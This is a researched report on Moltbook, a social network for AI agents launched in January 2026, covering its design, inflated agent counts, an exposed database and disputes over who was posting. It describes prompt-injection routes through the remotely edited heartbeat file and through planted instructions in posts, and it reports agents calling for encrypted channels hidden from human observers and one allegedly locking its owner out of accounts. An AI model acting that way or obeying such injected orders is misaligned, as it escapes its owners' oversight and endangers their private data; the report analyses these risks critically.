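# Matt Schlicht and the launch of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents

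## January 2026: why Schlicht built a forum for AI agents and how it worked

Moltbook is an internet forum for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it about six weeks later. It works much like Reddit. Agents post in topic forums called submolts, comment on each other's posts, and vote posts up or down. People can read everything, but the site's rules allow only agents to post, comment and vote. Within a week, Moltbook claimed on its front page to have 1.5 million agents.

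An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to carry out tasks with software tools rather than only answer questions. It can do some of this work without step-by-step instructions. Science News Explores' *Bots have their own social network, and it’s worrying experts* gives the example of an agent with access to someone's social media accounts, which could find friends' old posts or draft comments for the person to approve.

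### OpenClaw

Many of the agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, a free, open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. People gave it instructions through messaging apps they already had, such as WhatsApp or Discord. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* lists clearing inboxes and online shopping among the jobs they gave it.

Steinberger renamed the program twice in the week Moltbook opened, so reports from that week can seem to describe three different products. In early January it was called Clawdbot, a pun on Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. After Anthropic raised a trademark complaint, he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, keeping his lobster theme (lobsters molt). Moltbook takes its name from Moltbot. Steinberger disliked how Moltbot sounded and changed the name to OpenClaw on 30 January.

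OpenClaw runs around the clock on the owner's machine and sends its requests to an outside language model. It works with Claude, ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moltbook's data, describes three components. The gateway maintains the connections to messaging apps and runs the tools. Skills are text files that each tell the agent how to do a particular kind of task. The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to go through a checklist of recurring tasks, even if the owner hasn't written anything.

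Moltbook depends on the heartbeat, because without one an agent would visit the forum only when its owner asked. The checklist is a file on the owner's computer, HEARTBEAT.md, and the standard prompt in OpenClaw's documentation tells the model to read it and "Follow it strictly". By default, the heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's ordinary chats, so the model receives those chats along with the checklist. An agent can therefore post about its owner's work or private affairs even if nobody mentioned them that day.

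### Schlicht and Clawd Clawderberg

Schlicht had been involved with viral websites and bots for most of his working life. *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how in 2007 he streamed someone playing Halo 3 for 72 hours on the live-video service Ustream, and the traffic crashed the site. The next year he moved to Silicon Valley and went to work for Ustream's founders. About ten years before Moltbook, he started Octane, a company that made bots for Facebook Messenger. In *Full Interview* (2026), with the technology talk show TBPN, he said the idea failed because language models did not exist yet and the bots people could build were "really, really stupid". Octane AI now sells product quizzes and shopping assistants to online stores. Schlicht said he spends every day vibe coding, which means building software by telling an AI what to write.

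When Clawdbot became popular in his online circles in January, Schlicht wanted to try it. He told TBPN that he kept seeing posts from people who were impressed by the program but could not think of a use for it, and that he thought they lacked imagination. He bought a Mac mini, a small desktop computer, to run it. Steinberger had been telling people they did not need one, but Schlicht liked being able to see the machine and walk past it. He named his agent Clawd Clawderberg, after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

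Schlicht then wanted to give the agent "a purpose that was more than just managing to-dos or answering emails", as he told the New York Times in a remark quoted by Lichtenberg. He decided to make Clawd Clawderberg the founder of a social network for agents, the first by his account. Euronews (2026) reported that he told NBC News he had done it out of curiosity, and that he had also handed the agent the running of the site, including making announcements, welcoming new members and moderating. On TBPN he also traced the idea to a game he had once imagined, which he said Moltbook was "the most dumbed down version of". It would be something like World of Warcraft, but the player would talk to an AI character that only half listened, and might wake up to find it had done something surprising.

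Schlicht may also have had a commercial motive. Lichtenberg pointed out that Moltbook makes a great advertisement for AI agents, which Schlicht's company sells. But that overlap is the only evidence Lichtenberg gives for a marketing plan, and Schlicht told TBPN that making money was not his main focus at the time.

Schlicht said on X (formerly Twitter) that he had not written "one line of code" for the site and had supplied only "a vision for the technical architecture", according to Complex. It is less clear which AI wrote the code. Lichtenberg says Clawd Clawderberg built the site from scratch on Schlicht's instructions, while Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* credits the prototype to Schlicht and the agent together. On TBPN, Schlicht said only that he "basically vibe coded it", a few minutes after naming the coding tools he uses every day, so the agent may have done less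 of the building than these accounts suggest.

Accounts differ on when Schlicht built Moltbook. Platformer has him beginning work on Wednesday 28 January, the day it launched. In the TBPN interview, which came out on 3 February, Schlicht said he had built the site "over the weekend". He cannot have meant the weekend just past, because the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had already described the site on Friday 30 January, in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The weekend of 24 and 25 January would fit Schlicht's other remark, that it all started "a week, week and a half ago".

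The agent's name, Clawd, comes from one that Steinberger dropped on 27 January, and the site's name, Moltbook, comes from the one he adopted that day. Schlicht therefore probably set up the agent first, and he can hardly have named the site before the 27th. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), another study of the site's data, gives the 27th as the launch date, and the data that Zerhoudi and colleagues collected start on the same day. Most likely, work began over the weekend of the 24th, a version of the site was online by the 27th, and the public opening followed on the 28th. Platformer's version seems to compress these events into one day.

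Schlicht recalled on TBPN that the site initially sat unused for about three hours, until he messaged a friend who had a Clawdbot and begged him to sign the bot up.

### Why the agents got an API

Schlicht's main design decision was to give agents an API, a set of web addresses through which a program reads and posts, instead of web pages. He had asked what a social network would look like if agents were its first users. An agent "doesn't want to use a website", he said on TBPN, so it should get API calls that it can "curl". Curl is a standard command for sending a request to a web address.

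The reasoning is sound as engineering. Web pages are designed for people looking at a screen and using a mouse. To use one, an agent has to open a browser, work out from the layout which box takes the text and which button sends it, and work that out again whenever somebody redesigns the page. With an API, it sends a short piece of text to a fixed address and gets labelled text back, which is the kind of material language models handle best. Moltbook's ordinary web pages are for its human audience.

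### From a link to a first post

Agents get their instructions from a file called skill.md. Version 1.7.0, which Schlicht published under his account name and which Playbooks' *moltbook skill* reproduces, consists mostly of sample commands interspersed with encouragement. To start, owners only had to send their agent one sentence with a link to skill.md and an order to follow the instructions there, according to the homepage as Willison recorded it.

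The agent then registers. It sends the site a name and a line about what it does, and the site returns an API key, a claim link and a short verification code. The API key is a secret string that goes along with every later request, and whoever holds it can post as that account. At this point the account exists, but its status is "pending". The agent forwards the claim link to its owner, the owner posts a verification message on X, and the status changes to "claimed". (Each of these messages also advertised Moltbook to the owner's followers.)

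The next step in the skill file is the heartbeat, for which the agent adds an entry to its own HEARTBEAT.md. Under that entry, if at least four hours have passed since the last Moltbook check, the agent should download a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server, follow it, and record the time. Not all agents run on OpenClaw, and the skill file suggests that those without a timer check Moltbook whenever they think of it or their human asks.

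After that, the agent can do most of what a Reddit user can. It can fetch the newest or most popular posts, publish text or a link, comment, reply to comments, upvote or downvote, search, and subscribe to submolts. It can also create a submolt, which it then owns, and there it can appoint moderators and pin up to three posts. The file limits each account to 10 posts and 50 comments an hour. That allows 240 posts a day, far more than an agent that checks the site every four hours would be likely to write.

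Suppose a physics teacher has an agent, Pipit (both are invented), running on OpenClaw's default settings. At 9:00 she sends it the link over WhatsApp. Pipit reads skill.md, registers, stores its key and sends her the claim link, and by 9:10 the teacher has posted the code on X. Pipit adds the Moltbook entry to its checklist and leaves the time of the last check blank. When the timer fires at 9:30, there is no earlier check on record, so Pipit downloads heartbeat.md, fetches the latest posts, comments on one about telescopes and records the time. When the timer fires again at 10:00, only half an hour has passed, so Pipit doesn't visit Moltbook. This repeats every half hour until 13:30, when four hours have passed and Pipit returns to publish a post about a lesson plan it helped with that morning. At 16:00 the teacher tells it to answer a reply to that post, and it does so immediately, because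 Moltbook's instructions let owners give orders between checks. Pipit checks again at 17:30, 21:30, 1:30 and 5:30. In the first 24 hours, the timer fires 48 times, and Pipit checks Moltbook on six of those occasions.

Schlicht told NBC News, in an interview of 30 January, that agents check Moltbook every 30 minutes or so, much as people check their feeds. But the interval in skill.md was four hours, and Willison quoted that rule on the day the interview appeared. Schlicht may have been thinking of OpenClaw's timer, which fires every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some Anthropic logins, according to OpenClaw's documentation). Or he may have been describing a change he was about to make, because Zerhoudi and colleagues quote a version of skill.md with 30 minutes in place of the four hours. The file is the better evidence for the launch itself, and under its rule agents would have made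 routine visits about an eighth as often as Schlicht said.

### Orders from a file on someone else's server

Willison liked Moltbook a lot but immediately saw the problem with this arrangement. The entry in the agent's checklist is little more than an instruction to download a file and follow it, and whoever controls Moltbook's server can rewrite that file at any time. Every agent picks up the new text at its next check, without needing its owner's approval. Willison drily hoped that the site's owner would never turn on its users and that nobody would ever break in. Anyone who misused the site could do more than mislead visitors, as they could on an ordinary website, because they could give orders to programs with access to their owners' email and private data.

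The language model might refuse malicious instructions, and Willison granted that the latest models were better at spotting them, but he thought them "a very long way from being guaranteed safe". People were also buying Mac minis to run their agents on a separate machine. This protected their old computers but not their email, and Willison objected that the same people then connected the new machines to their private email.

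Later changes to the site's instructions support his account of the mechanism, though these were harmless. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived snapshots and found six changes between 27 January and 9 March. New rate limits and content filters altered the agents' behaviour immediately, and daily posts fell by half after a redesign of the heartbeat file at the start of March. Gentler advice, such as a suggestion to upvote good posts, had no visible effect until it became an explicit step in the checklist. The agents' failure to act on gentle advice offers little security, since an attacker would presumably write explicit steps.

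### What the owner's post on X was supposed to guarantee

The skill file relied on owners to prevent misuse by their agents. Under the heading "The Human-Agent Bond", the version that Playbooks reproduces lists three guarantees that the verification message on X was meant to provide. Each X account could have only one bot, which would keep out spam. Humans would be accountable for their bot's behaviour. The site would admit "Verified agents only", so that members could trust each other.

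The claim of accountability is the best supported. A claimed agent's profile includes its owner's name and X handle, so a reader who objects to a post can find out whose agent published it. The promise of verified agents is weaker, because a message on X shows only that somebody with an X account has the code. The API accepts any request with a valid key, so the message doesn't prove that a language model wrote the account's later posts. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* notes that Moltbook does not verify whether an agent is autonomous or operated by a person.

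The limit of one bot per X account applies only when someone claims a bot, which happens after registration. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe registration as a single API request with no proof of identity, and the skill file doesn't restrict how many accounts one person can register without claiming them.

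## The first week: how Moltbook reached 1.5 million agents and what that number counted

Schlicht told TBPN that the friend he begged to sign up during those first three empty hours was Matt Van Horn. By 29 January he was announcing "over 50+ AI agents" in a post on X reproduced by the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026). In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) used a copy of the site's public data to count one post from 27 January, 44 from the 28th, about 400 from the 29th and about 7,400 from the 30th.

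The number of agents then grew much faster than the number of posts. The homepage showed 32,912 agents in Willison's screenshot from 30 January, and 1,361,208 when the Daily Caller News Foundation checked it late the next morning. The count had passed 1.5 million by the evening of 1 February, according to *Moltbook hits 1.5 million users in 4 days* (Çıtak, 2026), and Platformer gave the same figure on 2 February. It was above 1.6 million by 5 February, according to the Associated Press report *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026).

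| Date | Agents, by the site's count | Posts | Comments | Posts per 100 agents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 32,912 | 3,130 | 22,046 | 9.5 | Willison |
| 31 January | 1,361,208 | 31,674 | 232,813 | 2.3 | Daily Caller News Foundation |
| 1 February | over 1.5 million | 62,499 | over 2.3 million | about 4 | Çıtak |
| 2 February | 1.5 million | over 124,000 | not given | about 8 | Platformer |
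| 5 February | over 1.6 million | not given | not given | – | Huamani |

Between 30 and 31 January, the number of agents grew 41-fold and the number of posts tenfold.

### Growth through X

When TBPN asked what had brought in the first thousand bots, Schlicht credited the requirement that each agent "has to get paired with a human on X". Some followers who saw an owner's verification message sent the link to their own agents, then posted verification messages that reached another set of followers. Schlicht said this sped up "because people saw other people doing it".

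This is a plausible account of the first few thousand agents, which is what he was asked about, but it can't explain the million that followed. A message appears on X only when someone claims an agent, which is a separate step from registering it. On 31 January, Moltbook reported "1.2M+ agents registered" and "10K+ verified humans" in an X post that the Daily Caller News Foundation reproduced. If each verified human had posted one message, there were about 120 registered agents for every message. Some people may have seen a message and registered an agent without claiming it, but 120 agents per message is a lot to attribute to word of mouth.

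Moltbook also got attention from people with very large followings. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI with 1.9 million followers on X, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. (A takeoff is a period in which AI improves extremely fast.) Platformer reported that the screenshots he was quoting were fake. Elon Musk said Moltbook marked the "very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence.

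Holtz dates the widespread attention to 30 January. On that day, agents or their owners created 4,464 of the 4,532 submolts in his data. Only 486 of these forums had any posts by the following morning.

Karpathy soon became much less enthusiastic. He had tried the system only in an isolated computing environment, and *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying "even then I was scared". He now called it "a dumpster fire" and advised people not to run such software on their own computers, because it put their private data at high risk. He also pointed out that people had set language models talking to each other before.

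### The MOLT token

Some people had a financial stake in the attention Moltbook received. A cryptocurrency token called MOLT began trading on 30 January on Base, a network belonging to the crypto exchange Coinbase. It was a memecoin, a token whose price depends on the popularity of a joke or news event. Traders exchanged more than $100 million worth in the first 24 hours, according to The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral*. The total value of all MOLT tokens peaked at $93 million and had fallen to $25.7 million by 3 February.

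Nobody has established who issued the token. Neither The Defiant nor DL News' *What is Moltbook?* could verify a link to Moltbook, and Schlicht did not immediately respond when DL News asked him. The token's name is weak evidence of a link, because unconnected developers often launch memecoins around whatever is popular. Netflix, for example, had no part in a token named after its series *Squid Game*, according to DL News.

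### Most accounts had never posted

By 30 January, Moltbook had 3,130 posts, so at most 3,130 of its 32,912 accounts, just under 10%, had ever posted. By 2 February, at most about 124,000 of its 1.5 million accounts, or 8%, had posted. The real shares were lower because some agents posted many times.

An agent might have commented without posting, so comments need counting too. On 30 January there were 25,176 posts and comments in total, so at least 7,736 accounts had neither posted nor commented. On 31 January the total was 264,487, so at most about 19% of the 1.36 million accounts had done either.

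The method stops working on 1 February, when the site reported more comments than agents. But a few accounts can write many comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in two weeks of data.

Researchers have also counted active agents directly. Holtz found 6,159 that had posted or commented by 11:30 UTC on 31 January, under half a percent of the 1.36 million shown on the homepage a few hours later. He probably missed some, because the homepage also showed more than twice as many posts as he had collected. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) gives the most complete count for the launch period, about 124,000 active agents in the busiest week, which is still only about 8% of 1.5 million.

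Many of the active accounts did not stay long either. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured the time between each account's first and last visible action over the first twelve days. The median was two and a half minutes. The data included only the first 100 comments on each post, so some of these accounts may have returned unseen. Still, an agent that followed the skill file's four-hour schedule would normally have left traces over a much longer period.

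### The exposed database

On 31 January, 404 Media reported that anyone could take over any agent on Moltbook. The hacker Jameson O'Reilly had found the flaw and demonstrated it to 404 Media's reporters, who used it with his permission to update his Moltbook account, according to *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*. The cloud security company Wiz found the same problem independently and published a report on 2 February.

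Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service popular with vibe coders. Websites built on Supabase normally include a key that any visitor can find in the page's code. This is safe as long as the database has rules limiting which records the key can open. Moltbook's database lacked those rules, so anyone who found the key could read and change the site's data.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* lists what was open:

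- about 1.5 million API keys, one for each registered agent
- 35,000 email addresses, which were supposed to be private
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained passwords for other services, such as OpenAI API keys

The API keys let an intruder post as any agent, including Karpathy's. The ability to change existing posts was arguably worse, because agents read them. An intruder could have hidden instructions in a popular post for thousands of agents to read, a technique called prompt injection. O'Reilly described a worse variant to Gizmodo, in which the attacker plants the instructions in an agent's own past posts, which the agent is more likely to trust.

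Wiz reported the flaw in Moltbook's database at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook made its first fix 83 minutes later. Wiz then found it could still edit posts, and proved it by rewriting one. Moltbook blocked this too, and had secured the last exposed tables by 01:00 UTC, just under three hours after the report.

Anyone who had copied the API keys before the database was closed could keep using them until they were replaced. Li reports that Moltbook reset all the keys, and that owners had to reconnect their agents by hand when the site restarted on 3 February. O'Reilly had assumed that Schlicht had not replaced them, because doing so would lock every agent out and Moltbook had no obvious way to send out new ones. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but it may have been shorter or only partial, because the site's own figures show the number of posts doubling between the evening of 1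 February and the next day.

### How vibe coding got the blame

Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher who reported the flaw, blamed it on how Schlicht had built the site. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "completely vibe-coded with zero human touch" and reports that he had seen the same kind of exposure in many other vibe-coded apps. In its gentler written report, Wiz traces the problem to a single configuration setting and argues that a person still has to check security because AI coding tools do not yet handle it on the developer's behalf.

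O'Reilly put more of the blame on haste. He told 404 Media that two short database commands would have protected the keys, and that he kept seeing people "ship fast, capture attention, figure out security later". These explanations are fairly compatible. A hurried programmer could have made the same mistake by hand, but someone who writes no code, and perhaps reads none, has fewer chances to notice it.

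Schlicht's best-known response to a security warning, "I'm just going to give everything to AI", was about a different flaw from the open database. O'Reilly had earlier tricked Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, into signing up for Moltbook, and he offered to help Schlicht secure the site. Schlicht gave that answer and asked O'Reilly to send whatever he had. O'Reilly sent instructions for the AI and heard nothing for a day, during which he found the open database.

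Gizmodo's *It Turns Out ‘Social Media for AI Agents’ Is a Security Nightmare* presents the remark as Schlicht's answer to O'Reilly's findings in general, so readers could easily take it as his response to the exposed database. According to 404 Media, Schlicht later contacted O'Reilly for help. He did not respond to requests for comment from 404 Media or the Associated Press. On TBPN, two days after Wiz's last fix, he warned listeners to be careful about connecting their agents to Moltbook and said the problems were "all going to be like fixed".

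### 17,000 owners and 1.5 million accounts

The database also listed the agents' owners. Wiz counted about 17,000, or one for every 88 registered agents, and concluded that Moltbook "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". According to the skill file, each X account was limited to one bot, so if Wiz was right, owners were breaking the rule on a large scale.

But the figure of 88 is misleading because the list covered only claimed agents. Claiming was optional in practice, as *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) also notes, and unclaimed agents still counted towards the total on the homepage. O'Reilly told Gizmodo that just over 16,000 of the 1.5 million accounts had been verified. With about 17,000 owners on record, that is roughly one claimed agent per owner, the ratio stated in the skill file.

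The other roughly 1.47 million accounts had no confirmed owner. Wiz's average divides them among the 17,000 people on the list, although no published evidence shows that those people registered them. Some may have run hundreds of unclaimed agents, but an average can't show that. Moltbook applied its rule of one bot per X account to only about 1% of the accounts, and the rule seems to have held for those.

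The source of the rest is partly known. Moltbook did not limit registrations, so a short program could create accounts in bulk. Huamani reports that Nagli told the Associated Press he had ordered his own agent to register a million. The Daily Wire puts the number at about 500,000. The Defiant cites another security firm, Codekeeper, as saying that a single OpenClaw bot created more than 500,000 accounts. This may be the same episode.

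If Nagli's figure is right, one researcher's test produced about two thirds of the 1.5 million agents. Without them, Wiz's ratio falls from 88 agents per owner to 29. If the test produced 500,000 agents, the lower figure, the ratio without them is 59. Wiz warns in its report that anyone could register millions of agents "with a simple loop", but does not mention that its own researcher had registered any.

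Moltbook distinguished registered agents from verified humans in its post of 31 January, but its homepage kept showing the larger agent count, which was still rising three days after Wiz published its report.

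## February 2026: what Schlicht said Moltbook was for, and the dispute over who was posting

Schlicht described his plans for Moltbook while its homepage was showing 1.5 million agents. His fullest statement is the TBPN interview, which aired live on 2 February, according to TBPN Digest's *Matt Schlicht built Moltbook in a weekend* (2026). The full recording came out the next day. The published transcripts are machine-made and get names wrong (Moltbook becomes "Motebook" or "Moat Book"), but they agree on the substance.

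### Time off for agents and a show for people

Schlicht wanted Moltbook to be a place for agents to go when they were not working. He wrote on X that he and his bot had made a place for bots to spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind" (NPR, 2026). An agent's spare time is time when its owner has given it nothing to do. On TBPN he called Moltbook a "third space". The phrase echoes "third place", the sociologist Ray Oldenburg's term for places that are neither home nor work, such as cafés and bars.

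He imagined this growing into "a parallel universe", where every person in the real world has a bot in the digital one. The bot would work for its owner and then hang out and vent with other bots, much as people scroll through TikTok after work. Schlicht said that if President Trump joined, his bot would be extremely popular, but that a bot could also become famous first and make its owner famous. According to NPR, he also said on X that the agents were creating a civilization. The Week's *Moltbook*, citing Business Insider, reports that he called the site a harbinger of the world to come.

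Schlicht said people would watch all this for fun. He compared having an agent on Moltbook to owning a Tamagotchi, the handheld digital pet of the 1990s, and the site to *Survivor*, the reality show set on an island. The bots were on the island, and he and Clawd Clawderberg had to get "producers with cameras" to the right spots. The producers would be AI programs that picked out threads worth watching, for people to share on X, TikTok and YouTube. He had not solved this yet. When a host asked where a newcomer should start, he said there were so many submolts that he didn't know.

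Schlicht's most businesslike plan was a central identity for agents, modelled on Facebook's login. Many websites let people sign in with a Facebook account, which saves them from registering again and gives the site access to Facebook's users. A chess site for agents, for example, could accept Moltbook accounts in the same way and find its first players on Moltbook. Schlicht thought developers could build agent versions of anything people use online, including games, jobs and payments. He asked Y Combinator, a startup investor whose program he had once attended, to put out a call for companies built on Moltbook. Investors were phoning him during the interview, and he wanted to expand the team. He thought almost any business model could work on the site, but that making money could wait.

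Schlicht also agreed with Brian Kim of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that agents solve the cold start problem. A new social network has few posts, so few people visit, and so few people post. Even if it attracts early users, they may get bored and leave. Schlicht said agents are "going to just keep doing it".

This is true of an agent with a working timer, which will return to the forum whether or not anyone else is there. But many accounts seem to have become inactive within minutes of their first activity. A timer also doesn't bring back the human audience. Schlicht allowed for this when he said agents would produce content people found interesting if he designed the site correctly.

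### Why he did not want to shut owners out

Some investors had asked Schlicht how he could stop people from influencing their bots. He told TBPN he found this "really stupid". He said that anybody could put a million bots in a simulation with no people involved, and that it would be "the most boring thing ever".

A host took him to mean that owners should give their agents a character to play, such as a friendly wizard who fights dragons. "Not even that," Schlicht replied. He was interested in the agent because it already had a job. Its owner had never told it to be anyone in particular, but had imprinted "part of your soul or your personality" on it by working with it. Nobody knew what it would talk about now that it was among other bots, he said. It would do what its owner said, but it could also act alone, in ways that might fit the owner or be surprising. He thought people were paying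 attention because of this uncertainty.

So Schlicht treated the agents as only partly autonomous. He accepted that people got their agents onto the site, and BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* reports that he told The Verge the same thing. He also didn't mind who was behind any particular act. Early on, an agent had created a submolt for reporting bugs in Moltbook, and others began posting failed API requests there with the server's replies, which helped him make repairs quickly. He said a person might or might not have told the first agent to do it, and added, "I don't really care. It's great either way."

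That attitude makes sense for bug reports, which are just as useful no matter who thought of filing them, but it is harder to defend for a show that people watch because the agents might surprise them.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's work with its owner shapes what it posts. The blogger Scott Alexander collected examples in *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten. One agent, whose Indonesian owner used it to remind his family to pray five times a day, commented on other agents' posts from an Islamic perspective. When another agent wrote that it felt it had a sister, this one replied that under Islamic jurisprudence the relationship probably counted as real kinship. Nobody has ruled out that the owner asked for such comments, but they are what we would expect if Schlicht's account is right.

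Alexander also found agents playing stock characters, including a pirate called Captain Clawd. In his follow-up, Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, he called these characters "maximally boring," which was roughly Schlicht's objection to the wizard.

### Did Moltbook suggest topics?

One of the hosts noticed that the agents wrote mostly about being AI agents, and hardly ever about cars, politics or humor. He asked whether Moltbook's instructions caused this. Schlicht said that Moltbook did not suggest or control what agents talked about, and that the choice was "entirely up to that AI agent on its own". He said that if an owner talked to an agent a lot about physics, it would probably post about physics.

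He was wrong about suggestions, at least according to the copy of the skill file on Playbooks. It ends with six "Ideas to try", including "Start discussions about AI topics" and creating a submolt for the agent's own field, with coding help and debugging as examples. The copy is undated, so Schlicht may have added these lines after the interview. But its installation commands still use the name Moltbot, which Steinberger dropped on 30 January, so it may well be an early version.

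The line about AI topics, like Moltbook's other gentle advice, probably had little effect by itself. Two other facts explain the narrow range of subjects better. Many of the agents ran on Claude, and Alexander notes that Anthropic had already seen two copies of Claude drift into talk of cosmic bliss when told to discuss whatever they wanted. The skill file also introduces Moltbook as "The social network for AI agents", which may be enough to make a language model write about being an AI agent.

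The file's instructions to obey owners are much firmer. It lists sample requests, such as "Post about what we did today", and adds "if they ask, do it!" The owner chose the subject of any post written on request, and readers can't tell such posts from the ones an agent wrote unprompted.

### People posing as agents

People could also post without an agent. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, got onto Moltbook by copying the curl commands from the agents' instructions and sending them himself.

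Many of the posts that made Moltbook famous were fakes or advertisements. Platformer lists one in which an agent appeared to publish its owner's credit card details, and another showing a test, supposedly invented by agents to keep people out, that required 10,000 clicks in under a second. The post Karpathy shared, about needing private spaces away from human observers, came from a person pretending to be a bot, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation described by Business Today (2026). Several other posts about private communication seem to have promoted commercial services. Alexander found that Eudaemon_0, a prominent agent that campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, favored an app its owner had made. He attributed this to "excessive AI loyalty", perhaps with some direct human control.

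Even careful readers had trouble telling these apart. The Center for AI Safety's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* lists the calls for secret languages and encrypted channels among the site's troubling posts. It also describes an agent that spammed other agents after its owner told it to "save the environment", and allegedly locked him out of his accounts until he unplugged it. The newsletter warns that such posts may come from pranksters or from owners' prompts. Alexander had looked at what appears to be the same story and didn't believe it, because it would have required far more skill than any other OpenClaw agent had shown.

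The fakes most undermine the idea that machines were plotting in public, which Schlicht had not claimed but other people had read into the site. They also undermine two of his own aims. Viewers of his version of *Survivor* need to know that the contestants are real, and a login service is of little use if Moltbook can't tell whose account it is vouching for. The fake Grok account carried a genuine verification from Grok's account on X. Moltbook also already had an account called DonaldTrump, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, was leaving spam on hundreds of posts, apparently to promote a memecoin.

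Popularity was just as easy to fake. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, by far the most on the site. Alexander concluded that its owner had found a way to fake votes, and noted that a Shellraiser memecoin had a supposed market value of $4.35 million. If people can fake votes, a bot's upvotes are weak evidence that anyone likes its posts.

### Theatre, or an early version of something real

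Other critics thought that even the genuine agents had little autonomy. MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "AI theater" and, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *On Moltbook* (2026), described the bots' posts as "more puppetry than autonomy". The magazine also quoted Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agent systems for businesses, as saying that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Petar Radanliev, an AI and cybersecurity expert at Oxford, made a milder version of the point to the BBC. Lichtenberg quotes him as preferring the term "automated coordination", because the agents ultimately need people to tell them what to do.

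Greyling is right that a person has to install the agent, write its prompt and send it to Moltbook. But he goes too far if he means that a person orders each post, because OpenClaw's timer can start a visit without the owner writing anything. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, more carefully distinguished three kinds of post in Fortune (2026): those by people, those by AI, and "some kind of middle thing", where the AI writes but a person has guided the topic.

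Schlicht's idea of a paired agent belongs in that middle category, so human influence alone is no objection to it, but the kind of influence matters. When Alexander searched X for the prompts owners had used, he found only four people or agents willing to discuss them, and most of the prompts were some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". The sample is tiny, but if it was typical, many agents were seeking attention because their owners told them to, and their posts would be poor evidence of the work they did with their owners.

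Willison had a different explanation for the talk of consciousness and rebellion. He told the New York Times that the agents were playing out "science fiction scenarios they have seen in their training data", the text a language model learns from. Much of that text comes from Reddit, so the models had also seen plenty of forum posts to imitate. This is a strong reason not to take an agent's complaints about its owner as evidence of resentment. It also weakens Schlicht's talk of a civilization, but hardly affects his hope of entertaining people. The Times article, in an extract on Willison's blog, describes Willison as entertained by bots that coaxed each other into talking like machines in a classic science fiction novel.

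The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 went furthest, saying that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". It cited the inflated agent count and people posting as bots. Even if Moltbook was marketing for Octane AI, as Lichtenberg suspected, that would not show who wrote the posts.

Alexander supplied the best-known evidence on the other side. He asked his own agent, which ran on Claude, to take part in Moltbook, and its comments were much like everyone else's. This shows that a language model could have written the typical post, but not who wrote any particular one, and his agent joined in only because he asked. Alexander added that comments were appearing too fast for people to have typed them all, which seems right, though a simple script can also post in bulk.

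After the first weekend, Alexander suggested judging Moltbook by its causes and effects. He asked whether an agent that complained about a cryptocurrency project was really working on one, and whether it avoided such projects afterwards. He also asked whether agents that founded a religion forbidding tool use on the Sabbath then stopped using tools on that day. He concluded that Moltbook was "not too real yet". Agents had started religions, political movements and businesses, but had abandoned nearly all of them. He attributed this to the short time models could keep at a task, and expected it to change as they improved.

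Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more impressed in *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026). Many of the agents used Anthropic's model, so he had some stake in the matter. He called Moltbook a "wright brothers demo", meaning that it was crude but worked. He said earlier demonstrations had mostly involved tens or hundreds of agents, while Moltbook had tens of thousands and was the first "agent ecology" to combine such scale with "the messiness of the real world". He wondered what would happen once agents could pay each other or offer people money for tasks, and once developers trained new models on the site's threads.

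His claim about scale holds despite the problems with Moltbook's figures, because the fullest count of active agents also exceeds the tens of thousands he spoke of. It also holds if humans influenced the agents, since scams and meddling owners are part of the mess he was describing. Calling Moltbook an ecology is harder to justify, because that depends on how far the agents responded to each other.

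### A puzzle for keeping people out

Later in February, Moltbook introduced a test to tell agents from people. It reversed the usual CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for a person and hard for a program. Anyone submitting a post had to solve a lobster-themed math problem, written in deliberately garbled text, within a short time limit. A language model can read such text and answer quickly, while a person would usually run out of time.

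The test makes it harder to post by hand, as Rogers had done. But critics soon noted that a person can still write a post and use a short script to pass the puzzle to a chatbot. An owner can also dictate a post to an agent, which then solves the puzzle. A correct answer therefore shows that a language model was available when the post was submitted, but not that the model wrote it.

### What Schlicht said about risk and privacy

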